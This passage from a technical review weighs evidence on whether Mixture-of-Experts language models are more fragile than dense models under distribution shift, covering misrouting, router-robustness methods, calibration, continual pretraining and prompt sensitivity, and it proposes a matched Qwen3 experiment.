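The MoE model does better than the dense model as long as the router picks the correct expert, and its advantage grows with the noise. It does much worse if a false signal leads the router to pick the wrong expert, which does not use the relevant feature and amplifies the false signal. The dense model also responds to the false signal, but its smaller coefficients limit the damage, and it still uses the relevant feature. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that a dense model may handle some cases of misrouting better.

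The theory thus supports the third premise if misrouting is common and contradicts it if misrouting is rare. Sun and colleagues assume it is rare. They prove that a simple classifier can learn to route almost perfectly, but only when the data divides into blocks.

It is uncertain how well language data fits this picture. Sun and colleagues found block patterns in the first layer of Llama-2-7B, a dense model, and the patterns became clear after they removed the smallest internal values. In a test on artificial data with overlapping blocks, the MoE model kept a lead of 9 to 10 percentage points, but the researchers supplied the correct expert for every input, so misrouting could not occur.

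Results on internal values from T5-small, a language model, were mixed but mostly favoured routing. Linear classifiers were trained on these values, either one alone or several with a router, and strong noise was then added. Performance fell less with the routed classifiers on three of four tasks, for example by 7.7% against 10.3% for the best alternative on a test of grammatical acceptability. On the fourth, sorting news articles by topic, it fell by 7.8% against 3.9%. An image experiment also favours the MoE model, but it is hard to interpret because that model received higher-resolution images than the dense one.

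Rewording also differs from the theory's random noise, which affects every feature equally and averages out. A change from formal language to slang moves many tokens' vectors in a consistent direction, so it could act more like the false signal in the last row of the table.

### Forcing tokens to the wrong experts

Teng and colleagues measured how much misrouting harms a language model by replacing each token's highest-ranked experts with experts from the middle of the router's ranking. The model had 746 million total parameters, 290 million of them active, and 32 experts per layer.

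The loss on text from six domains rose from 3.19 to 7.25, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell from about 4.1% to 0.07%. The experts in this model are far from interchangeable, and misrouting on this scale would make the model useless.

This seems to conflict with the small effect of random selection in *UniPool*, but that experiment changed one layer at a time. Teng and colleagues describe replacing each token's experts without limiting the change to one layer, so errors in early layers would feed into later ones.

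The forced change was also much more drastic than a small disturbance would cause. When scores shift slightly, an expert just below the cut-off replaces one just above it, and in the image experiments such swaps did little harm. Experts ranked close together may be good substitutes for each other while experts from the middle are poor substitutes for those at the top, which would reconcile the two findings. The third premise would then hold for input strange enough to push the selection far down the ranking, but not for ordinary rewording.

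### Training experts for imperfect routing

Teng and colleagues propose a training method that aims to make misrouting less harmful without changing the router's design. It adapts distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on its worst-performing groups of examples. Here the groups are the experts in each layer.

1. The model processes a batch of text as usual, which gives a loss for every token.
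2. Each selected expert receives a share of the token's loss, in proportion to its routing weight multiplied by the size of its output.
3. The method averages each expert's shares over the batch and smooths the result over many batches, giving $\hat{\ell}_i$.
4. It updates a weight $\mu_i$ for each expert, so that experts with higher losses receive more weight:

$$\mu \leftarrow \text{softmax}(\mu + \eta\,\hat{\ell}\,).$$

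5. Training minimises the experts' losses multiplied by these weights, so tokens that went to struggling experts count for more.

Forced misrouting more than doubled the loss under both training methods, to 7.25 with ordinary training and 7.07 with the new method. The increase over normal routing was 4.06 with ordinary training and 3.89 with the new method, which is 4.3% less.

The effect on unfamiliar data was smaller still. On 60,000 examples from six families of benchmarks that the model had not seen in training, the mean loss was 3.157 with the method and 3.151 without it. The gap in loss between the best and worst experts narrowed by 7%, but that has little value to a user if the average does not improve.

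The method's design may explain why the gains are modest. Like ordinary training, it trains each expert only on tokens the router sends to that expert. The weights it assigns are also nearly equal. With $\eta = 0.001$, the best setting for the smaller model, two experts whose smoothed losses differ by 1 receive weights that differ by only about 0.1%.

In a model with 10.3 billion total parameters, the method raised the average score on seven ordinary benchmark tasks from 66.3% to 67.7%. Experts also became more specialised by domain, with the mutual information between expert and domain rising by 13%. Greater specialisation therefore did not make misrouting more harmful. Teng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on rare domains, where they expect it could matter more.

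### Making the selection steadier

Li and Wicker change the router so that small disturbances are less likely to change which experts it selects. Their method treats each expert's score as uncertain. A small added network takes the token's vector as input and predicts a correction to the scores, how much the scores might vary, and which ones tend to vary together. The model then draws several sets of scores from the resulting distribution, converts each set to softmax shares, and selects the experts with the highest average shares. During training, a penalty keeps the corrected scores close to the original router's.

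A version that needs less compute learns a temperature for each token. A high temperature makes the experts' routing probabilities more equal, and the model picks experts at random according to those probabilities. Tokens with ambiguous routing therefore go to a more varied set of experts.

Li and Wicker report that the approach made routing 38% more stable under noise in three fine-tuned MoE models, with less than 1% more computation. It also improved the detection of unfamiliar input by 12% on a standard measure. Better detection could be useful on its own because a system that detects unfamiliar text can pass it to a person or another model.

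A router can be stable and still route poorly. If it sent every token to the same experts, it would be perfectly stable but would waste the rest. The 38% figure is therefore evidence that expert selection became less sensitive to noise, but not that unfamiliar text reached more suitable experts.

### Reusing routes from similar cases

Lyu and colleagues try to route unfamiliar text better by looking up similar cases. Their method, kNN-MoE, builds a memory from questions with known answers and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

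For each token in this reference set, the method stores the vector that enters the router at every MoE layer. It then adjusts the routing scores in all layers slightly, in the direction that makes the correct next token more probable, and stores the adjusted scores with the vector. When a new token arrives, the method finds the stored vector closest to it and mixes the two sets of scores:

$$s_{\text{final}} = (1 - \lambda)\,s_{\text{router}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{memory}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_{\text{memory}} \rVert^2}.$$

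If the stored vector is almost identical to the new one, $\lambda$ is close to 1 and the model follows the stored route. If nothing similar is in memory, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the model routes as usual. Using several neighbours instead of one generally worsened the results.

The table gives overall accuracy on six benchmarks of science, medicine, general knowledge and programming.

| Method | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
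|---|---|---|---|
| Original router | 26.8 | 43.3 | 52.9 |
| Fine-tuning the router only | 25.4 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| Fine-tuning throughout the model | 27.3 | 43.9 | 56.4 |
| kNN-MoE | 27.5 | 43.9 | 53.7 |

The experts did not change, so the gains show that the original routes were not always the best available. This is some of the most direct evidence of misrouting on real questions. But the overall improvement is less than one percentage point, which suggests that either misrouting hurts performance only slightly on these benchmarks or the method corrects only a small part of it.

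As the third premise implies, the gains were concentrated in questions whose text OLMoE predicted poorly. Lyu and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by how well the model predicted their text. On USMLE, a set of medical licensing questions, accuracy rose by 6.3 points for the worst-predicted third and 1.4 points for the middle third, and fell by 1.1 points for the best-predicted third. The pattern was similar on three of the other four benchmarks they examined this way. They infer that badly predicted text is further from what the router learned, but such text may also be harder. The stored routes come from questions in the same benchmark, so they may capture its typical answers as well as better routes.

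The method needs labelled examples that resemble the new text. With 250 examples from MedMCQA, another medical benchmark, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 66.0%, and with 1,000 it rose to 66.7%. A developer who expects medical questions can collect such examples in advance. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the examples don't protect against a shift nobody anticipated. A compressed version of the memory added about 4% to the time per question and 9% to memory use for OLMoE.

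Other methods search for better routes while the model is running. According to Lyu and colleagues, C3PO (2025) adjusts the routing scores for each question using similar examples that the model answered correctly, and needs about five times the usual computation. In their tests on OLMoE, it raised accuracy on MMLU from 46.8% to 48.0%, slightly more than kNN-MoE did. Accuracy barely changed on USMLE and fell from 27.3% to 24.2% on GPQA. These two benchmarks had fewer reference examples, and C3PO discards those the model got wrong.

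Lyu and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Su and others that needs no reference set. It adjusts the routes to lower the model's prediction loss on the text it has already received. In principle, it is better suited to unexpected shifts because it adjusts the routes using the unfamiliar text itself. However, routes that help the model predict a question's wording may not be the best for answering it.

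### Combining experts' predictions under shift

Experts that have learned different things can also protect a model against distribution shift. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) studies shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a model that must judge whether one sentence follows from another may learn to answer yes whenever the two share many words.

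In one study, a BERT classifier had several experts at its final layer, each making its own prediction. A training penalty encouraged the router to send different inputs to different experts, so that the experts would rely on different patterns. At test time, the predictions were combined cautiously, on the assumption that any of these patterns might have stopped working. The paper reports that this made the classifier significantly more robust to changes in shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Specialisation helps here because a shift that makes one expert's shortcut unreliable may not affect another's.

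*Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster et al., 2026) examines when a model's stated confidence remains reliable. When a calibrated model reports 70% confidence, for example, it is right 70% of the time. If the router sends each input to a single expert and every expert is calibrated on its own inputs, the whole model is calibrated too. It stays calibrated if some experts start to receive more inputs, provided that each expert remains as accurate as before at each level of confidence.

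Blending the experts' predictions removes this guarantee. Suppose two combinations of weights and predictions both produce a blended confidence of 70%, but the model is right 80% of the time with the first and 60% with the second. If both are equally common, the model is calibrated. If the second becomes three times as common as the first, the model is right only 65% of the time when its confidence is 70%, even though no expert has become less reliable and no new kind of input has appeared.

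Wong and colleagues propose weighting training examples in proportion to $e^{\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the example's loss, so that high-loss examples count more. A more selective version does this only when the experts disagree or when the blend of experts does worse than the best single expert. They tested small classifiers with four experts. One task was to detect toxic comments, and they looked separately at comments that mention demographic groups.

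| Method | Accuracy on these comments | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 86.7% | 0.105 |
| Ordinary MoE | 86.6% | 0.108 |
| MoE with each expert calibrated separately | 86.6% | 0.101 |
| MoE with high-loss examples emphasised | 86.8% | 0.037 |

The new training reduced the calibration error by about two-thirds, while calibrating the experts separately hardly helped. In a test on ambiguous images, the error fell by a similar proportion, but accuracy dropped from 63.7% to 61.2%.

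The single classifier was almost as badly calibrated as the ordinary MoE model, so the experts do not seem to be the main cause of the poor calibration. Wong and colleagues did not train the single classifier with the same emphasis on high-loss examples, though doing so might have helped it as much.

They expect blending to cause more trouble in large MoE models, because more experts allow more combinations. But their theory does not apply directly to language models, because it assumes that each expert predicts an answer. An expert inside a language model produces a vector for later layers to process, so it has no confidence of its own to calibrate.

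## Mixture-of-Experts and dense models compared on shifted data

The fourth premise of the fragility argument is that a dense model loses less performance than an MoE model under distribution shift. A fair test needs two models that differ only in architecture, trained on the same data and measured on both familiar and shifted text. Few studies come close to this. Whether the premise holds also depends on which sense of robustness one uses.

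### Familiar and unfamiliar text

In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, an early large comparison, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) trained six dense models and four MoE models on 300 billion tokens of English books, news, encyclopedia articles and web pages. The MoE models had 512 experts in every other layer and activated two per token. They tested the models on unfamiliar text from the 22 sections of the Pile.

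On held-out text from the training collections, MoE models matched dense models trained with 8 to 16 times as much compute, but on the Pile they matched only those trained with 2 to 4 times as much. The advantage almost disappeared on the Pile's mathematics problems, where the largest MoE model had a perplexity of 7.63 and the dense model with similar compute had 7.66.

The table gives perplexities (lower is better) for seven of the models. The 207-billion-parameter MoE model is the counterpart of the 1.3-billion dense model, and the 1.1-trillion MoE model of the 6.7-billion dense one, although the MoE model in each pair used almost 30% more compute.

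| Model, total parameters | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Familiar text | The Pile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1.3 billion | 3.6 | 12.48 | 12.36 | −1% |
| Dense, 6.7 billion | 17.1 | 9.82 | 10.05 | +2% |
| Dense, 13 billion | 32.7 | 8.97 | 9.39 | +5% |
| MoE, 15 billion | 0.4 | 12.58 | 13.97 | +11% |
| MoE, 52 billion | 1.3 | 9.58 | 11.40 | +19% |
| MoE, 207 billion | 4.5 | 8.76 | 10.28 | +17% |
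| MoE, 1.1 trillion | 22.3 | 6.80 | 9.11 | +34% |

At equal compute, the MoE models performed better on the shifted data, the first sense of robustness, than their dense counterparts did on every section of the Pile. Their robustness gap, the second sense, was clearly worse. The largest MoE model's perplexity rose by 34%, compared with 2% for its dense counterpart.

The dense models also do better on the Pile than MoE models that match them on familiar text. The 52-billion-parameter MoE model has a perplexity of 9.58 on familiar text and 11.40 on the Pile. Judging by the two largest dense models, a dense model with the same perplexity on familiar text should reach about 9.9 on the Pile. The 207-billion-parameter MoE model did slightly better than the largest dense model on familiar text but clearly worse on the Pile. These results are the best evidence for the fourth premise, though the dense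 models in such pairs used 7 to 13 times as much training compute.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that the largest MoE model was unusually good at text that closely resembled its training data, and not unusually bad at anything else. The six collections held only 112 billion tokens, so the models went over them 2.7 times on average, and the largest MoE model had about ten parameters for every unique token. Results on the sections of the Pile fit this explanation. The largest MoE model was far ahead of the 13-billion-parameter dense model, which used about one and a half times the compute, on Wikipedia (6.65 against 8.56) and on the web pages in OpenWebText2 (7.06 against 8.79). The training data included Wikipedia and an earlier version of OpenWebText, so the models had probably seen some of these pages. The dense model was slightly ahead on scientific papers, emails, film subtitles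 and mathematics problems.

The extra experts brought a large improvement on familiar text and a small one on unfamiliar text. This produces a wide robustness gap, but the MoE model still outperforms a dense model of equal compute on both kinds of text.

### Fine-tuning in the same study

The MoE models did much worse when Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned them on single tasks. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning for one pair with similar training compute.

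| Task | Dense, 1.3 billion | MoE, 207 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 58.4 → 74.1 | 70.5 → 42.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 74.6 → 71.2 | 78.2 → 68.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 58.1 → 67.4 | 60.9 → 50.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 49.4 → 67.4 | 50.8 → 51.0 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 76.8 → 93.8 | 78.1 → 80.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 58.7 → 79.6 | 54.2 → 77.5 |
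| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 55.3 → 84.1 | 52.6 → 78.7 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.6 → 94.8 | 50.9 → 90.3 |

After fine-tuning, the MoE model scored lower than the dense model on all eight tasks, including five on which it had started ahead. On WinoGrande, a two-option task, it fell to chance. The dense model therefore coped better with the change in training data as measured by final scores. It also did better as measured by change from the starting scores, except on BoolQ, where the MoE model improved more.

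This is only weak evidence of the overfitting that the second premise predicts. Before fine-tuning, the models chose answers by the probability they gave to the words. For fine-tuning, Artetxe and colleagues added a new output layer that scored each answer, so a fall from 70.5 to 42.2 could mean that the new layer learned the task badly. Accuracy on new examples cannot distinguish this from memorising the training examples. The researchers also kept the version of each model that did best on validation data, which should have limited the harm from training for too long.

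The fine-tuning settings were probably a large part of the problem. Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned the MoE models the same way as the dense ones, and acknowledged that another method might suit MoE models better. *ST-MoE* later found that the two kinds of model need nearly opposite settings. Instruction tuning on many tasks also reversed the dense models' advantage. The 2021 table is therefore better evidence about the effect of these settings than about what MoE models can do.

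### Restyled reviews

*MoE-RBench*, a 2024 benchmark by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, found the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned MoE and dense models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tested them on ten altered versions of the reviews. Two versions changed individual words, for example into Shakespearean ones. The other eight rewrote whole sentences in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or poetry.

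The paper reports that two of the MoE models led their dense counterparts by an average of 2.35 percentage points on the altered reviews and 1.35 on the originals. The 2.35 figure seems to be a mistake, because the scores in the paper's table give an average lead of 1.92 points, as does its summary of findings. The next table averages the ten altered versions for all three pairs.

| Dense model and MoE model | Original reviews | Altered reviews | Robustness gap |
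|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base and Switch-base | 93.8 and 94.5 | 88.8 and 90.2 | 5.0 and 4.3 |
| Pythia-410M and MoLM-350M | 92.4 and 94.4 | 87.0 and 89.4 | 5.4 and 5.0 |
| OpenLlama-3B and LlamaMoE-3B | 96.8 and 96.6 | 90.8 and 91.1 | 6.0 and 5.5 |

The MoE models have higher accuracy on altered reviews and a smaller gap in every pair, though the two gaps in each pair differ by less than one point.

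The paired models also differ in more than architecture. LlamaMoE's developers split the feed-forward layers of LLaMA-2-7B, a larger dense model, into experts and trained the result further. OpenLlama-3B is a separate project's imitation of Meta's Llama models, so LlamaMoE may owe its robustness to LLaMA-2-7B. MoLM uses experts in both its attention and feed-forward layers, while Pythia has no experts. T5-base and Switch-base are the most closely matched pair, with the same pretraining data and about the same computation per token.

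Sentiment classification is also a narrow task. A model chooses between two labels, and one strongly positive or negative word is often enough to determine the label, whatever the style of the text. A rewording that would cause a model to answer a medical question incorrectly might not change its sentiment label.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also compared MoLM's routing for original and altered reviews. The number of tokens sent to each expert changed most in the middle layers, and changed more with heavier restyling. They argue that the router helps by sending unusual text to different experts. The evidence is only a correlation, because restyling changes the words themselves and they did not force the altered reviews back onto the original routes. But it shows that routing can shift considerably while accuracy falls only a few points, which is some evidence against the third premise.

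### Harder shifts and the effect of settings

In one of the same paper's harder tests, the models learned from ordinary sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, and were then tested on pairs without the superficial cues that give the answer away. Across the three pairs of dense and MoE models, accuracy fell by 9.8 to 11.7 points for the dense models and by 8.7 to 9.6 points for the MoE models.

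Another test used BOSS, a collection in which each task has one familiar dataset and three shifted ones. Two of the MoE models beat their dense counterparts on the shifted data in all three tasks. Results were more mixed for the drop in score from familiar to shifted data. MoLM led Pythia by 1.7 points on familiar sentence pairs but by only 0.3 on shifted ones, so its score dropped more than Pythia's.

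These leads depend heavily on fine-tuning settings. The table gives accuracy on the sentence-pair task in BOSS. The ordinary setting applies the same 10% dropout rate inside the experts as elsewhere.

| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base (dense) | 85.4 | 48.8 | 36.6 |
| Switch-base (MoE), ordinary dropout | 88.5 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| Switch-base (MoE), chosen settings | 88.7 | 52.2 | 36.5 |
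| Pythia-410M (dense) | 83.1 | 46.5 | 36.6 |
| MoLM-350M (MoE), ordinary dropout | 84.4 | 45.2 | 39.2 |
| MoLM-350M (MoE), chosen settings | 84.8 | 46.8 | 38.0 |

With ordinary dropout, both MoE models had a larger gap than their dense counterparts, and MoLM also did worse than its counterpart on the shifted data. Stronger dropout in the experts and a load-balancing penalty improved the results. Chen, Zhao and colleagues evaluated these settings on the shifted data itself and describe no similar search for the dense models. Someone who fine-tuned all four models in the usual way could have concluded from this task that MoE models are less robust than dense ones.

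The 2022 paper *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* found that Mixture-of-Experts image classifiers transferred better to unfamiliar kinds of images than comparable dense classifiers did.

### Training on new kinds of data

*Continual Pre-training of MoEs* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-matched comparison of pretrained language models. They trained four MoE models and a dense model with about the same computation per token on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then trained each on another 200 billion tokens, mainly of either German or code. The MoE models had about 2 billion parameters, 500 million of them active. Two had 8 large experts per layer with one active, and two had 31 small experts with three active, plus a shared expert. In each pair, one model used the usual load-balancing penalty and the other used Sinkhorn routing, which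 balances the load directly as it assigns tokens to experts.

Thérien and colleagues tested the fourth premise before the second stage, when they measured the loss on German and code of models trained only on English web text. The first three rows below show these results. The rest show how the models' performance on English changed after the second stage, with "forgetting" as the rise in loss on English web text.

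| Measure | Dense | Four MoE models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on English web text | 2.88 | 2.65 to 2.71 |
| Additional loss on German | 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Additional loss on code | 1.15 | 1.03 to 1.17 |
| Forgetting after training on German | 0.066 | 0.037 to 0.042 |
| Forgetting after training on code | 0.059 | 0.044 to 0.050 |
| English benchmark accuracy | 49.8% | 54.1% to 55.7% |
| Points lost after training on German | 1.7 | 2.0 to 3.2 |
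| Points lost after training on code | 0.6 | 1.9 to 2.4 |

On German, every MoE model had a lower loss and a smaller gap than the dense model. On code, every MoE model also had a lower loss, but only the two with small experts had a smaller gap. The two with large experts had about the same gap as the dense model.

This contradicts the gaps that Artetxe and colleagues found. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Thérien and colleagues trained their MoE models on about 200 tokens per total parameter, whereas Artetxe and colleagues' 1.1-trillion-parameter model had 0.1 unique tokens per parameter. If an MoE model's gap is wide mainly when it has room to memorise its training text, the gap should shrink when data is plentiful. The studies also differ in sparsity and in the kind of shift, so this is only a plausible explanation.

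The MoE models forgot less than the dense model when forgetting was measured by loss. They lost more points of accuracy on ten English benchmarks, but still scored 2 to 5 points higher than the dense model afterwards. The dense model may have lost fewer points partly because it started closer to chance and had fewer to lose.

Thérien and colleagues also trained a dense model and one MoE model from scratch on the old and new data together. These controls help separate forgetting from the difficulty of fitting two kinds of text into one model. Combined training on English and German left the dense model with an English loss of 2.938, almost as high as the 2.946 it had when it learned German second. Most of its apparent forgetting of English therefore came from limited capacity. Relative to these controls, learning German second raised English loss by 0.008 in the dense model and 0.021 in the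 MoE model. For code, the increases were 0.073 and 0.069. The MoE model's lower forgetting thus seems to come from its greater total size, as Thérien and colleagues suggest, and not from any special resistance to change. The controls used a different learning rate schedule, which makes such small differences uncertain.

### Replay and load balance

All the figures for forgetting come from models that kept training on some old data, a practice called replay. English made up 40% of the second-stage text when the new language was German, and 30% when the new data was code. Without replay, one MoE model's forgetting after German rose from 0.037 to 1.055, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct English token by about 65%. Replay also reduced forgetting in the dense model, so the router isn't necessarily the cause.

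The model without replay changed its routing more than the model with replay. In every layer, its routing choices matched the original model's 10 to 15 percentage points less often. The changes were largest in the first few layers. Thérien and colleagues suggest that large changes there may be linked to forgetting, but the experts and attention layers also changed, and the experiment did not separate their effects from those of routing.

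The routers adapted quickly to the new text. With the load-balancing penalty, the busiest experts received far more than their share of tokens just after the switch to German, but the load was even again within 500 training steps, or about a billion tokens. With Sinkhorn routing, the switch disturbed the load only slightly, though the load was less even in the long run. The load was most uneven on a kind of text the model had never trained on, such as German for the English-only models. The English-only MoE models still predicted German better than the dense model did.

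### Sensitivity to the format of a prompt

None of these studies tests whether a model answers a question differently when someone rephrases it, which is what most users would notice. The most relevant recent evidence favours dense models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as "Answer:" or "ANSWER::".

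Qin and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They measured how the words of a question combine to produce the model's score for the correct answer. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

$$I_{ab} = v(a, b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing),$$

where $v$ is the score when the model sees only the words in brackets and a mask hides the others. The measure of sensitivity is how much such interactions change between two formats, averaged over all the important ones:

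$$\frac{|I - I'|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|I| + |I'|\right)}.$$

The instability score is 0 if an interaction between words stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. For example, the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, a score of 0.03. Another combination of words went from 0.518 to −0.059, a score of 2. All 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so their interactions were unstable whatever their architecture.

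Four pairs had a similar number of active parameters. The table gives their sensitivity on two sets of questions, ARC (school science) and MMLU.

| MoE model | Dense model | ARC, MoE and dense | MMLU, MoE and dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, chat | Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 1.665 and 1.606 | 1.640 and 1.625 |
| OLMoE, base | OLMo-1B, base | 1.714 and 1.632 | 1.717 and 1.658 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | Qwen3-4B, base | 1.642 and 1.568 | 1.680 and 1.599 |
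| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct | Qwen3-4B, instruct | 1.580 and 1.483 | 1.617 and 1.551 |

The MoE model was more sensitive every time. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the router, which may send the same question to different experts when the format changes, but they did not examine the routing.

Some of the pairs are weaker evidence than they appear. The first compares models from different generations. The second uses OLMo-1B for comparison, which is atypical because it was less sensitive than the larger OLMo-7B, while larger models were usually more stable. OLMoE scored about the same as OLMo-7B. Among the instruction-tuned models, OLMoE was slightly less sensitive than the dense OLMo-2-1B.

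The Qwen3 pairs are better matched because the MoE and dense base models used the same pretraining data, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). But Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters, while the MoE model activates only 3 billion. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.639 on ARC. If sensitivity falls smoothly with the logarithm of size, a dense model with 3 billion parameters would score about 1.54, roughly halfway between the two models in the last row. The difference in active parameters may therefore explain about half of the gap between them.

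Size also matters in the Mixtral comparison. Mixtral activates 13 billion parameters, and its base version was less sensitive than the dense Mistral-7B. If models should be compared by total parameters instead, dense models look much more stable. The dense Qwen3-32B scored 1.406 on ARC against 1.580 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, though the dense model does about ten times as much computation per token.

Qin and colleagues reported the same ranking of MoE and dense models when they paraphrased or reordered open-ended instructions. They mainly tested the Llama 2 family, whose MoE models, such as LlamaMoE, were built from pieces of a dense model.

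It is also unclear what the measure implies for a user. Models with higher sensitivity tended to give less consistent answers, but 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The calculation also requires thousands of versions of each question with words masked out. This masking is itself a distribution shift, so an MoE model might score badly because it handles masked text badly. Still, this is the only evidence about phrasing that compares models from the same family, and it supports the fourth premise.

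### Accuracy on reworded questions

No published test seems to measure how much accuracy matched MoE and dense models lose when questions are reworded. The large recent studies of rewording use dense models, or commercial ones whose developers have not disclosed the architecture.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and checked that the meaning had not changed. They tested 13 models, including six dense Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the Qwen3 models were 4.4 to 6.3 points less accurate over all the phrasings than on the original wording. The smallest model lost 4.4 points and the largest 5.4. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the four smallest Qwen3 models did better across the phrasings than on the original wording, and the two largest did worse.

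Individual answers changed more than these averages suggest. Across all the models, the most common answer to a question's paraphrases differed from the answer to the original question in up to 23% of cases. Dense models have no router, so misrouting cannot explain the changes in their answers, and much of language models' sensitivity to wording is unrelated to experts.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of change separately. For each kind, it records the largest drop in accuracy that any variant caused and averages it over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The open-weight models in its main comparison are all dense, and three belong to the Qwen3 family.

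| Change to the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split or merged words | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 7.2 | 16.5 | 5.4 |
| Paraphrase | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Typing errors did far more harm than paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to process, so paraphrases written by people could do more harm. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that the harm also depends on the task. Heavy typing errors cut Qwen's accuracy on mathematics problems in several languages from about 40% to 27%, while 10% noise hardly affected its judgements of whether one sentence follows from another.

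Tests on small classifiers give weak evidence that experts hold up better under shift. When Sun and colleagues twice swapped neighbouring words in sentences, the score on a test of grammatical acceptability fell by 0.23 for a single linear classifier and by 0.11 to 0.18 for routed ones. On sentiment and news topics, the swaps made almost no difference to either kind.

A difference in performance between an MoE model and an unrelated dense model can't be attributed to the experts, because dense models can also respond very differently to the same change in prompts. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a thesis that builds on a 2024 study by Wahle and colleagues, tested 26 kinds of linguistic change in prompts. Changing the forms of words improved summaries by 23.6% in Command R+ and worsened them by about 16% in LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 7B.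 All three models are dense, yet their results differed by about 40 points.

### A test that would decide the matter

The Qwen3 family already allows a better test, because Qwen3-30B-A3B can be compared with three dense models. Qwen3-4B has a similar number of active parameters, and Qwen3-32B has a similar total. Qwen3-14B should be close in ordinary accuracy, since the *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that the MoE base models perform about as well as dense ones with five times the active parameters. The comparison with Qwen3-14B is the most useful for testing the claim that a dense model "loses less", because both models would start from similar accuracy.

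The test could proceed as follows.

1. Take questions on knowledge, reasoning and specialised subjects such as medicine, and write several versions of each. Some should be paraphrases by people, and others should add slang, typing errors or a new format.
2. Check that each version has the same answer. Faghih and colleagues used a language model and a separate test of whether each version implies the other, and human annotators agreed with 92% to 98% of the results.
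3. Run every model on every version, and report accuracy on the original, accuracy on the altered versions, and the gap between them.
4. Repeat the unaltered questions under different running conditions, to see how often answers change for reasons unrelated to wording.

Without the fourth step, an experimenter could mistake rounding noise for sensitivity to wording, because servers process requests in batches and the composition of a batch slightly affects how numbers are rounded. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when only the batch changed, MoE models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave at least as many different answers to the same prompt as dense models did. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured small numerical disturbances in the scores models give to possible next tokens, and found that 0.003% exceeded 0.5 in a dense model,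 compared with 9.87% in an MoE model.

Average accuracy would not be enough. Suppose one model always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and always misses the other 30, while another answers every question correctly in 7 of 10 phrasings. Both are right 70% of the time. Romanou and colleagues distinguish them by splitting the variance in correctness into a part due to the questions, $V_{\text{item}}$, and a part due to the phrasing, $V_{\text{prompt}}$. Their brittleness score is

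$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}},$$

which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

The test would also have to be large. If rewording changes whether a model is right on 12% of questions, independently for each model, a test with one rewording for each of the 2,781 questions that Faghih and colleagues used would measure the difference between two models' gaps to within about 1.8 points, with 95% confidence. Measuring it to within 1 point would take about 9,200 questions. Most of the differences between gaps in *MoE-RBench* were about 1 point or smaller.

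Even a clear difference between the Qwen3 models might come from some detail of their training. The strongest test would be to train several MoE and dense models from scratch on the same data, with different random starting points. Li and colleagues have already compared models at equal total size and compute, and they trained their main models on at least 20 tokens per parameter because undertrained ones could give misleading results. If the dense models still had the smaller gap at equal ordinary accuracy, forcing the reworded questions back onto their original routes, as proposed earlier, could show whether routing was the cause.
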